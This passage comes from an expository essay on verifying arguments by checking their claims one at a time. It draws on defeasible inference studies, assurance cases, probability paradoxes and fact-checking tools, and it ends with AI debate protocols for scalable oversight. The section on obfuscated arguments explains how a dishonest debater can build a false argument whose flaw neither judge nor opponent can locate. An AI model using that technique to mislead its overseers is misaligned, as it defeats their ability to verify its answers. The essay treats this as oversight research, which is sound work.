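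In the defeasible task, the premise neither proves nor rules out the hypothesis. The judge reads a third sentence, the update, and decides whether it makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, people sitting around a table may be having a work meeting, but this becomes less likely once the judge learns that they are toddlers.

One of the researchers labelled the effect of the update on every atom in 1,761 examples, from −2 (strongly weakens) to +2 (strongly strengthens). In one example, a man stands beside his sculpture with a mallet and chisel, and the hypothesis is that he is trying to finish his sculpture for a church. The update says that he has just struck the granite for the first time. It affects the three atoms differently:

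| Atom | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| He is trying to finish something | −1 |
| The thing he is trying to finish is a sculpture | +1 |
| The sculpture is for a church | 0 |

The effects add up to zero, but the correct answer for the whole hypothesis is that the update weakens it. Srikanth and Rudinger found no strict rule for computing the overall label from the atoms. They compare the task to fuzzy logic, because a judge has to weigh the direction and size of each effect.

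The atoms are still informative. When most of them become less likely, the hypothesis usually does too. But when some become more likely and others less, the hypothesis can become more or less likely.

### Finding the atom that matters

Srikanth and Rudinger then looked for each example's critical atoms, which are the atoms that the update affects most strongly in the same direction as it affects the whole hypothesis. For the hypothesis that a man in an orange vest is standing on a dock, the critical atom depends on the update. If the update is that the vest is made of purple yarn, the critical atom is that the vest is orange. If the update is that the man is smiling on his boat, the critical atom is that he is on a dock.

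The last two columns of the table show how often each model was right about the whole hypothesis, depending on whether it was right about the critical atoms:

| Model | Whole hypothesis | All atoms | Critical atoms | Whole, if critical atoms right | Whole, if critical atoms wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.6% | 77.2% | 83.5% | 96.5% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% | 73.8% | 81.9% | 93.6% | 64.5% |
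| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 93.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.3% | 68.5% | 72.1% | 91.9% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.5% | 66.1% | 76.4% | 91.8% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.1% | 65.3% | 77.0% | 90.9% | 45.9% |

People scored 83.6% on whole hypotheses in an earlier study. In the first three columns, splitting appears to lower the models' scores more than it really does, because the models chose between two answers for a whole hypothesis ("more" or "less" likely) but among three for an atom ("more", "less" or "none").

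Surprisingly, GPT-4o was right about the whole hypothesis in three quarters of the cases where it was wrong about the atom that mattered most. Srikanth and Rudinger think this casts doubt on how robust its reasoning is. But the model may have interpreted the full hypothesis correctly and misinterpreted the atom because of its wording. In that case, its answer about the whole hypothesis would be the better guide to its reasoning.

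Critical atoms can't replace the missing rule, because their definition depends on the correct answer for the whole. They help explain a verdict someone already has, but a checker who doesn't yet know whether the fire began in the panel can't use them to decide which claim should count most.

The study also tested whether a model that handles a fact correctly in one situation does so in others. It grouped the examples by critical atom and defined a model's inferential consistency as the chance that two of its answers from the same group are both right or both wrong:

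*I* = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

Here θ is the model's accuracy within a group and E is the average over groups. The scores ranged from 74.5% for Llama 3 8B to 88.7% for GPT-4o. For example, all the models inferred that people who can easily touch the top of a train are probably tall, but several failed to infer the same about people whose long legs step across several logs at once.

A rough calculation suggests that these scores reflect little more than overall accuracy. With 1,761 examples and 349 different critical atoms, groups average about five examples. The formula in effect lets an example pair with itself, which would happen about a fifth of the time. If GPT-4o's errors fell at random, it would score about 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.926² + 0.074²), or 89%. The same calculation gives 74.5% for Llama 3 8B. Both results almost exactly match what Srikanth and Rudinger measured. So a model's correct answer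 about a fact in one context may be of little use in predicting its answer in another, and testing a judge once on a claim may not be enough to justify reusing it.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. But a better model wouldn't supply the missing rule, because the mixed effects on the atoms come from human labels.

### Critical questions

A supporter of closed checks can reply that arguments of the same type tend to fail in the same ways, so a checker can prepare questions about those failures in advance. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton did something close to this. He described dozens of common types of argument, which he called schemes, and gave each a list of critical questions. Several of them suit the fire report:

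| Type of argument | Critical question | Closed check for the fire report |
|---|---|---|
| From a sign | How strongly does the sign go with what it is supposed to show? | Does deep burning mark the origin in most workshop fires? |
| From a sign | Could other events explain the sign better? | No obvious version |
| From a witness | Was the witness in a position to know? | Could the neighbour see the panel from where he stood? |
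| From a witness | Is the witness honest? | Does the neighbour gain anything if the fire was electrical? |
| From an expert | Is this the expert's field? | Does the investigator have training in electrical fires? |
| From an expert | Do other experts agree? | Did a second investigator reach the same conclusion? |

This improves on checking only what the investigator wrote. The questions bring in exceptions he left out, and he can't avoid an awkward question because he doesn't choose them. Some closed versions of the questions lose a little of the original meaning, since a neighbour with nothing to gain may still be lying, but a judge can answer most of them from a small amount of evidence.

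The second question about signs should reveal the broken window, but it has no fixed list of answers. A fire specialist could replace it with several closed checks, such as whether a draught fed the fire at the panel, whether fuel was stored beside it, and whether firefighters reached that corner last. These checks come from knowing about fires, not from the scheme, and each new subject needs its own list.

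No such list is likely to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about laws of nature that allow exceptions. Stating every exception would be impractical, and there are some that people haven't yet encountered and may be unable to imagine. Early AI researchers had a similar difficulty with planning and called it the qualification problem. A program can check a short list of conditions for an action to succeed, but it then has to assume that nothing else will interfere.

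### How safety engineers handle defeaters

Safety engineers have worked on this problem in detail because they often can't rely on testing alone. It would take around 115,000 years of testing to show that an aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Engineers therefore write assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a claim such as "this system is safe". *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) presents a strict way to build and assess them.

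Assurance 2.0 doesn't accept defeasible steps as they stand. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim. They add a side-claim to make the step deductive:

(side-claim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent claim

For the fire, the subclaim could be "the panel is the most deeply burnt spot" and the side-claim could be "nothing except being the origin made the panel burn the most". Together they entail that the fire began in the panel, so the step is now valid, but all the uncertainty about draughts and fuel has moved into the side-claim. This helps a critic see the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

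Critics challenge a case by attaching doubts to it. A doubt can start as a vague feeling that something is wrong, which someone then investigates and turns into a specific defeater, such as a claim that a step is inadequately justified. If the defeater proves correct, the engineers change the argument, and perhaps the system too, or accept the flaw as an insignificant remaining risk. If it proves wrong, they can keep it on record for later readers.

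Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, work through an example about a newly installed electric light. The main claim is that the light is OK. It has subclaims that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side-claim that nothing else needs checking, and all of these pass.

A critic then objects that the light also has to keep working, and that any of the three parts could soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has yet checked how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the objection remains unanswered for them. The three original subclaims are still true, but the side-claim and the main claim no longer have support. The engineers have to expand the case to cover future failures.

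Their software needs three values (true, false and unsupported) to track this, because a yes/no check would have to record the unanswered objection as confirmed or refuted when it is neither.

Attaching a doubt to an argument is enough to stop the software from accepting it as valid. This is stricter than Pollock's account, in which a defeater has to be a reason against the conclusion or the inference. The stricter rule suits aircraft, where a missed flaw can kill people. But if doubts are easy to raise, a hostile critic could block a good argument for as long as it takes to answer them.

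Language models make it easier to raise doubts. According to Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, finding defeaters normally depends on the judgment, experience and creativity of experts, who have to repeat the work as requirements change. Their program uses language models to suggest defeaters. In first results on two systems, the models found defeaters that experts already knew about and feasible ones that nobody had foreseen. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge the quality of the suggestions.

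The models found unforeseen defeaters, which a fixed list of questions can't do, so this is the best sign yet that the reply could work at scale. But this early evidence comes from only two systems, and the models may have missed other important defeaters.

### "Is there any other defeater?"

Once someone has named a defeater, a closed check can deal with it. For example, a judge with the photographs and the firefighters' statement has a fair chance of answering "Did air from the broken window feed the fire at the panel?", which concerns only one window. But after checking every defeater on the list, the checker still has to ask whether there are others.

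That question also has a yes/no answer, but one example is enough to support a yes, while a no is a claim about everything that could bear on the fire, including facts that nobody has mentioned. An isolated judge sees the least of this material, and Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence even in short arguments about film reviews.

Arguing by elimination raises the same question. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a method that tries to refute every reason a claim might be false, an approach they trace to Francis Bacon in 1620. They point out that refuting the listed reasons establishes the claim only if there are no other reasons it could be false. Defeaters can also combine, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask engineers to consider hazards both individually and together.

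Pollock gives a mathematical reason why even a judge with unlimited time couldn't always rule out a defeater. Before accepting a conclusion *P* as safe, a reasoner would at least have to know that logic alone doesn't prove not-*P*. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a program can find a proof of any statement that has one, but no program can confirm, for every statement without a proof, that no proof exists. A reasoner that waits for this confirmation may therefore wait forever. Simpler logics avoid this problem, and for an insurer, an unknown fact such as the presence of a candle is a far more likely defeater than an undiscovered proof.

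In practice, people replace the question with one they can answer. There are several ways to do this:

- **Ask about the search.** Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the claim that engineers have identified all hazards with evidence that they diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. "Did the investigator follow the standard procedure for ruling out other causes?" is a good closed check. But a careful investigator can follow the procedure and still miss the candle.
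- **Ask an opponent.** A judge in court decides on the facts that the two sides present, and each side has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other. This turns unknown defeaters into named ones, provided the opponent has access to the evidence and enough room to explain it. Ought's opposing experts lacked that room.
- **Limit the evidence.** The checker can ask whether anything in the investigator's file defeats the step. This question has a definite scope, but the judge has to read the whole file, and the file may not mention the candle.

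Each replacement can get a correct yes or no while a defeater remains. Assurance 2.0 sets a stricter goal of "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that the people responsible are sure no remaining doubt would change the decision. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, accepts that full knowledge would require omniscience and that people can achieve only well-justified belief. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop searching for defeaters, based on the whole case and the consequences of a mistake.

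Pollock thinks people should act on the conclusions they have and withdraw them if a defeater turns up. A checker that follows this would record which defeaters the judges considered along with their verdict. If the insurer's file shows that the judges asked about draughts and stored fuel but not about other flames, whoever finds the candle will know that the judges didn't consider it.

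## Steps that hold only with some probability

An inference can fail even if nobody ever discovers why. Deep burning usually marks the origin of a fire, but not always, and the investigator may have no way to tell whether a particular fire is an exception. A judge who has to answer yes or no about such a step needs a threshold, such as accepting anything at least 90% likely. With any threshold short of certainty, the answers can make an argument look much stronger or weaker than it is.

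### Links and clues

Take an argument with twenty steps that must all hold. If the judge correctly considers each step 95% likely and the threshold is 90%, every step passes. How likely the whole argument is to hold depends on how the steps are related. Writing *p*ᵢ for the probability of step *i*,

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all *n* steps hold) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The lower one holds because the chance that something fails can't exceed the sum of the chances that each step fails. The upper one holds because the whole argument can't be more likely than its least likely step. For twenty steps at 0.95 the bounds are 0 and 0.95, and both can occur:

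| How the steps are related | Example | Chance that all twenty hold |
|---|---|---|
| They stand or fall together | Every step relies on one logbook, which is genuine with probability 0.95 | 0.95 |
| They are independent | Twenty readings from separate instruments | 0.36 |
| Exactly one is wrong | Twenty people had a key, one of them lit the fire, and each step clears one person | 0 |

The weakest-link rule always gives the upper bound, which is 0.95 in all three cases. To guarantee that the whole argument is at least 90% likely however the steps are related, the checker would have to raise the threshold to 99.5% for twenty steps and to 99.95% for two hundred.

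The opposite error happens when the steps are separate clues to the same conclusion. Say the odds that the fire began in the panel are 1 to 10 before anyone looks at the evidence, or about 9%. The investigator then finds five clues, each three times as likely to appear if the fire began in the panel as if it began elsewhere. This factor of three is the clue's likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for every clue gives

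(1/10) × 3⁵ = 24.3

The odds are now about 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. One clue alone would raise them only to 3 to 10, or 23%. A judge who sees one clue at a time and is asked "Does this make it likely that the fire began in the panel?" should say no each time, even though the five clues together make it very likely.

Asking only whether each clue makes the conclusion *more* likely would produce five yeses whether the clues were strong or weak. Five clues with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would together raise the probability only from 9% to 14%. Multiplying the ratios is also correct only if the clues are conditionally independent, which means that once the judge knows where the fire began, seeing one clue doesn't change the probability of seeing the others. If all five clues come from one misleading photograph, they may provide no more evidence than one clue.

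Adding a step to an argument whose steps must all hold can only lower the probability that they all do, while adding a clue that supports a conclusion makes that conclusion more probable. A list of yes/no answers about individual claims doesn't show which kind of argument the claims came from, and most real justifications contain both kinds.

### The preface and the lottery

Philosophers know these difficulties from two paradoxes. David Makinson described the paradox of the preface in 1965. An author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Her beliefs can't all be true together, yet both attitudes seem reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that it has no mistakes is only about 5%.

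In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Someone who accepts every claim that is at least 99% likely will accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, these claims contradict her knowledge that one ticket will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery produces the same contradiction.

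Both paradoxes combine two rules that seem harmless: accept whatever is likely enough, and accept whatever follows from the claims already accepted. A checker who applies a threshold to each step and then requires every step to pass uses both rules. The case of the twenty people with keys works like a small lottery, because one of them certainly lit the fire even though each of them probably didn't. The preface paradox is different in that a careful author could, by luck, have written a book with no errors.

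### A probability model for claims and evidence

The obvious repair is to let judges state probabilities and to combine these with the rules of probability theory. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, do this for the kind of text that FActScore checks. After extracting and decontextualizing the claims, their program retrieves passages that bear on them and builds a graphical model, which here means a probability distribution over every combination of true and false claims and passages. The model has three ingredients:

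- **Starting probabilities.** Each claim starts at 0.5. A passage from a trusted source starts at 0.99.
- **Links between passages and claims.** A language model decides whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The probability it assigns to its answer becomes the strength of the link.
- **Links between passages.** These work in the same way, with an extra label for passages that say the same thing.

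In one worked example, a first passage entails a claim with strength 0.8 and a second contradicts it with strength 0.9. The model multiplies the numbers for each combination and adds up the results. The combinations in which the claim is true have a total weight of 0.0864, and those in which it is false have 0.1854, so the claim's probability is 0.0864 ÷ (0.0864 + 0.1854), or 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second, but doesn't mention the claim, raises the probability to 0.59, much as the firefighters' account of the window restored the burn marks as evidence. A judge who compared the claim with one passage at a time would miss this effect.

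Marinescu and colleagues tested the program on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies, in which people had labelled 62% of the claims as supported. All the methods in the table used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

| Method | Claims judged supported | F1 | Average error in a biography's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 59% | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 38% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FactReasoner, each claim with its own passages | 42% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
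| FactReasoner, each claim with all passages | 60% | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| The same, with links between passages | 60% | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The best versions of FactReasoner clearly beat the older prompts, but nearly all of the improvement came from comparing each claim with every retrieved passage, including those found for other claims. Adding links between passages didn't improve the results, which Marinescu and colleagues attribute to most of these passages agreeing. The older prompts included only the passages retrieved for the claim being checked, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the probability model itself contributed. On four other datasets, which had no human labels, FactReasoner and its competitors had similar results.

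The numbers also depend on the quality of the links. When a smaller model assigned the links, the F1 score of the best versions fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The strength of a link measures a language model's confidence in the word "entailment", which isn't the same as how likely the claim is given the passage.

The model also still overcounts related evidence. Under its rules, one passage that entails a claim with strength 0.8 gives the claim a probability of 0.80, and a second such passage raises this to 0.94. The probability is still 0.94 if the model records that the passages say the same thing, because it treats both as almost certainly true and counts the support from each. The program removes duplicates, but it would count a press release and a newspaper's rewording of it as separate evidence.

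FactReasoner's main gap for checking justifications is that it has no links between claims. It estimates how well outside sources support "the panel is the most deeply burnt spot" and "the fire began in the panel", but not whether the first is a good reason to believe the second.

### Splitting changes the numbers people give

Human judges add a further difficulty, since dividing a possibility into parts can change how likely they think it is. People tend to give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", although these describe the same event. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H* compared with an alternative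 *A* is

P(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*) ÷ (*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*))

where *s* is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Naming the parts of a hypothesis, which psychologists call unpacking, brings more evidence to mind and raises *s*.

In a made-up example, a judge finds support of 6 for the panel and 4 for "some other cause", which makes the panel 60% likely. The checker then replaces "some other cause" with "the heater, a cigarette, arson or something else". If the judge now thinks of support of 2, 2, 2 and 1 for these, the panel's probability drops to 6/13, or 46%. The panel has fallen below a 50% threshold, although the evidence hasn't changed.

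Experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions, including that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the main hypothesis. The effect isn't universal, since naming unusual examples of a possibility can make it seem less likely. It also isn't clear which description leads to the better answer. The short one may have led the judge to overlook arson, or the long one may have given arson too much weight. Either way, whoever writes the questions can influence the answers. A long list of specific exceptions, like the critical questions for arguments from signs and witnesses, could make judges doubt a sound argument.

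According to *Support Theory*, the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies. A checker could therefore ask, "Out of 100 workshop fires like this one, how many would start at the panel?"

### Formulas for confidence in an argument

Engineers have tried for decades to calculate how much confidence a whole assurance case deserves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested the engineers' formulas in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Of the twelve proposals they found, five used Bayesian belief networks, which are graphical models with arrows between the claims, and one used weighted averages. The other six came from a family of theories that keep disbelief in a claim separate from a lack of evidence about it.

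The researchers first tried to reproduce each proposal's own example to make sure they had understood the method. They then looked for a similar argument for which the formula gave an implausible result, keeping the original structure and settings where they could. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve proposals. For most proposals, the only support was an example that gave a plausible result.

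A formula for calculating confidence can give the wrong answer. One of the twelve proposals gives an example in which confidence that a computation is correct is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the software meets it. With equal weights, a perfect proof and a worthless specification would give a confidence of one half, although the software would be doing the wrong thing. Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a single counterexample doesn't show that a formula is worse than human judgment. They argue that settling that question would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

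The most natural formulas also work poorly for large arguments. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe two that they used to recommend. One is the product rule, and the other adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. Adding the doubts gives the lower Fréchet bound, which is 0.4 for six subclaims at 0.9. Over a large argument, both formulas always produce very low confidence in the main claim, whatever the argument's structure. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either for general use.

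They trace the trouble to the fact that an argument can use several subclaims for different reasons. Logically, all of them must be true. But two subclaims may cover different situations, or they may address the same worry in different ways, as when engineers both test a program and analyse its code. In the second case, confidence in the main claim can be higher than confidence in the subclaims. Their new method therefore uses a different formula for each kind of step. They say that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, which is a weaker claim than saying that its results are accurate.

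Even with the new method, a logical review and a search for defeaters come first. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways, which is a reason to state probabilities as numbers. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

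Probabilities can therefore express the uncertainty that yes-or-no answers leave out, but before combining them, someone has to look at several steps together to decide how those steps are related.

### A false conclusion with no visible flaw

All of this assumes that judges can check every step. For very long arguments they would have to check a sample, which works only if flaws are common or somebody can point to them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that a dishonest arguer can often make an argument in which flaws are rare and nobody can point to them.

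Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. Each debater split an answer into smaller claims, and the debate moved to one of these, which was split in turn until the judge could decide a single small claim. They hoped that an honest debater would steer towards the flaw in a false argument. But dishonest debaters could build arguments in which both sides knew the conclusion was wrong and neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

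Their recipe is to choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that it implies the answer, and then defends each of these statements in the same way. A version in formal logic shows why this works. Let *F* be the false conclusion, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be unrelated statements that are each 50% likely. In logic, "*X* implies *Y*" is false only if *X* is true and *Y* is false. The dishonest debater makes four claims:

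| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| *B* implies *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true |
| (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Together the four claims prove *F*. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Splitting every claim again gives eight, then sixteen, and after ten rounds there are 1,024. Each is then 99.9% likely to be true, which passes any reasonable threshold, so a debater can use this form of the lottery paradox to get every step of a failed argument accepted. Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole argument a 37% chance of being right, but the true chance is zero because one claim is always false.

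Sampling doesn't help much here, because a checker who examines 100 of the 1,024 claims has about a 10% chance of finding the false one. If an argument could fail only when at least a tenth of its steps were wrong, 29 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding a wrong step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough or robust enough for random checks to find a flaw.

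Their debates did allow probabilities, with two adjustments, the first of which was to the scoring. Suppose a claim is 98% likely and the honest debater says so, while the other says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the true answer the higher probability wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score fixes this by penalizing a debater much more for giving the true answer a probability of 0.01% than for giving it 2%, so the exaggerator does worse on average.

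The second adjustment is to condition each probability on the earlier claims. In the table, the honest debater would give 3/4 for the first claim, 2/3 for the second if the first is true, 1/2 for the third if the first two are true, and 0 for the fourth if the first three are. The product is zero, which is correct. But the judge can't confirm those numbers without already knowing that *F* is false.

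A dishonest debater can also use the same doubts against a good argument by saying that it contains a flaw somewhere but nobody can tell where. Two honest physics arguments each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' probabilities for the last claims were no further apart than about 100% and 96%, so a judge often needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano think that is probably too much to expect of a judge.

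The evidence comes from a small number of hand-built arguments, without a systematic test of whether other experts could find the flaws. An honest expert might also notice that an argument looks needlessly roundabout. But if that suspicion rests only on a feeling gained from solving many physics problems, the expert will find it hard to break down into steps for the judge.

### Asking the judge about one step

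One response is to require debaters to write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, debaters can't rely on claims that nobody has worked out, so an honest opponent can read every step and challenge a wrong one. The human judge then only has to settle the challenged step.

The paper treats the judge as a stochastic oracle, which answers the same question yes or no at random with a fixed probability. It illustrates this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A follows a written plan, which includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the debate works like this:

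1. A states how likely a person is to say that the study has a clear flaw, for example 3/4.
2. Both debaters contribute to a random number, and A continues as if a person had answered yes with probability 3/4. Neither debater can fix the outcome alone.
3. Debater B can stop the debate if A's probability is wrong.
4. If B stops it, human raters answer that one question many times. A wins if their share of yes answers is close enough to 3/4, and B wins if it isn't.

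If B never stops the debate, A's final answer stands. The paper's theorem for uncertain judgments rests on these assumptions:

- **The full procedure works.** If someone followed the entire plan and asked the judge at every step, the result would be "yes" with a probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no.
- **The judge's answers are independent.** Each answer is a separate random draw with the probability that belongs to that question.
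- **The debaters can predict the judge.** In the theorem, they can consult the same oracle. They can also question separate copies of each other that don't communicate.
- **The result isn't too sensitive.** If the judge's probability of saying yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than *K* × δ, for some fixed number *K*. Mathematicians call this the *K*-Lipschitz condition.

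An honest debater who defends the right answer then wins at least 60% of the time, however much computing power the opponent has. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes a win more likely. The number of human answers grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the argument.

The last condition rules out a long chain of steps that must all hold. If each of *n* steps is almost certain, lowering every probability by a small δ lowers the chance that they all hold by about *n* × δ, so *K* is about *n*. The number of human answers grows with *n*², so checking every step once would take fewer. The method saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

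Even in a favourable case, the protocol is far from producing savings. With *K* = 1, the published version needs about 20 million answers to the challenged question. Constants like these are meant to make a proof work, and better ones may exist. But the protocol checks A's probability against the raters' answers to within 1/600, and an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 people for a margin of error that small.

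Independence is at least as hard to arrange, because judges can make the same mistake, as Ought's judges did about the film's activists. If 70% of raters misread a quotation, 70% counts as the correct probability under the protocol, and a debater who predicts it wins. The paper lists judges' wrong answers on some questions as an open problem.

### Letting the opponent admit doubt

A very long argument may be impossible to write out in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only one branch, but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The next round splits that subclaim,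 and a human judge decides the last subclaim.

Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent between rounds, or disagree with the judge at the end, in the direction she predicted. Bob loses whatever she gains. If she makes *q* subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which, Bob gives each a 1/*q* probability of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, where he is off by only 1/*q*, and gain very little, so Bob doesn't have to find the flaw as long as his doubts are reasonable.

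This creates the opposite risk that Bob defeats a good argument by being slightly doubtful about everything. The protocol therefore requires an honest argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero, when each answer about its subclaims is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with a probability of at most ρ × ε. This must hold however the mistakes are correlated.

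The mistakes may be related in any way. The worst case for a conclusion that needs all *q* subclaims is a lottery in which exactly one answer is wrong. With twenty subclaims and an ε of 0.05, the conclusion can then be wrong every time, so ρ has to be 20. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using probabilities conditional on other subclaims. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

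The main theorem covers questions where both a correct "yes" and a correct "no" have a proof that someone could check, in a reasonable number of steps, with the help of human judgment. The proof must split into *q* subclaims at a time, over *d* levels. The theorem makes one promise about honest provers and another about dishonest ones:

- **An honest Alice does well.** On all but a small share of questions, Alice must be able to answer the question and every subclaim correctly, and every step she might use must be ρ-stable. Then her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does.
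- **A dishonest Alice does badly.** For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

The second promise counters obfuscation and doesn't depend on stability. When a true argument is unstable, Alice loses, so the protocol errs towards rejection. Both promises concern average payoffs, so a single debate can still reward the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want to use the payoffs to train AI debaters to answer correctly in most cases.

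Bob's size is a practical concern. The theorem's limit on it grows with 2^(3q) for q subclaims, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but about 10¹⁸ for twenty. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of building him needs the correct answers at every stage, so training would have to find him some other way. The July 2026 version offers advice for experiments with language models and treats putting the protocol into practice as an open question.

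### Do ordinary arguments meet the conditions?

Some conclusions hold despite errors in the claims that support them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of whether most studies of a drug find that it works. If two thirds do, the majority survives even when up to a sixth of all the studies are badly flawed. Overturning it takes errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If only 55% were favourable, ρ would be 11.

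The five clues to the origin of the fire show how much the required level of confidence matters. Assume that a mistaken clue is worth nothing, so that losing one divides the odds by three. The probability drops from 96% to 89% with four clues, 73% with three and 47% with two. If *m* of the five have to fail before the conclusion does, ρ is 5/*m*. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρ to the power *d*, shown here for three levels of splitting:

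| What the conclusion needs | Failures that overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims to be true | 1 | 5 | 125 |
| A probability of at least 95% from the clues | 1 | 5 | 125 |
| At least 80% | 2 | 2.5 | 16 |
| At least 50% | 3 | 1.7 | 5 |

An insurer who only wants to know the most likely origin can rely on a fairly stable argument, but a criminal court that demands 95% certainty from the same clues effectively needs every step to hold.

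Stability also isn't enough by itself, because the prover has to be able to answer every subclaim. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they couldn't support that confidence with an argument whose steps a layperson could verify. An experienced investigator may correctly judge that no other cause fits better, based on the scene's resemblance to many others he has worked on. If he has to break that judgment into subclaims, he may be unable to say whether some of them are true.

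Mathematical proofs are the most unstable kind of argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Lean check mathematical subclaims and using debate for subclaims that rest on noisy evidence. They hope that all the questions that matter fall into one of these two groups. But a legal or medical justification can easily be a long chain in which each step is a matter of judgment and every step has to hold. Lean can't check those steps, and the chain is too unstable for debate.

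## Judgments that depend on everything at once

The line "No other cause fits better" has caused trouble for every method so far. Written out, it claims that

fit(panel, *E*) ≥ fit(*c*, *E*) for every *c* in *C*

where *E* is all the evidence and *C* is the set of possible causes. A checker can split this by cause, with one question about the heater, another about a cigarette and another about arson. Splitting it by evidence is much harder, because each of those questions is still about all of *E*.

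Philosophers call this kind of difficulty holism, the view that nobody can properly assess a part without considering the whole. The word covers at least three claims, some of which undermine isolated checks more than others.

### Three kinds of holism

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself. Scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis *H* together with auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, for instance that their instruments work. If the prediction fails, all that follows is

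¬(*H* ∧ *A*₁ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ)

At least one of the statements is false, but logic doesn't settle which. Suppose the investigator rules out the heater because the floor beneath it is barely burnt. He assumes that a heater fire would have burnt the floor and that nobody has replaced the boards since. If either assumption is wrong, the heater could still have caused the fire.

This is manageable, because the question about the heater can include the assumptions, and other judges can check them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the stronger claim in 1951 that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone convinced that the heater was to blame could decide that the photographs show a different floor. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much else they would have to give up, which a check on one belief doesn't measure.

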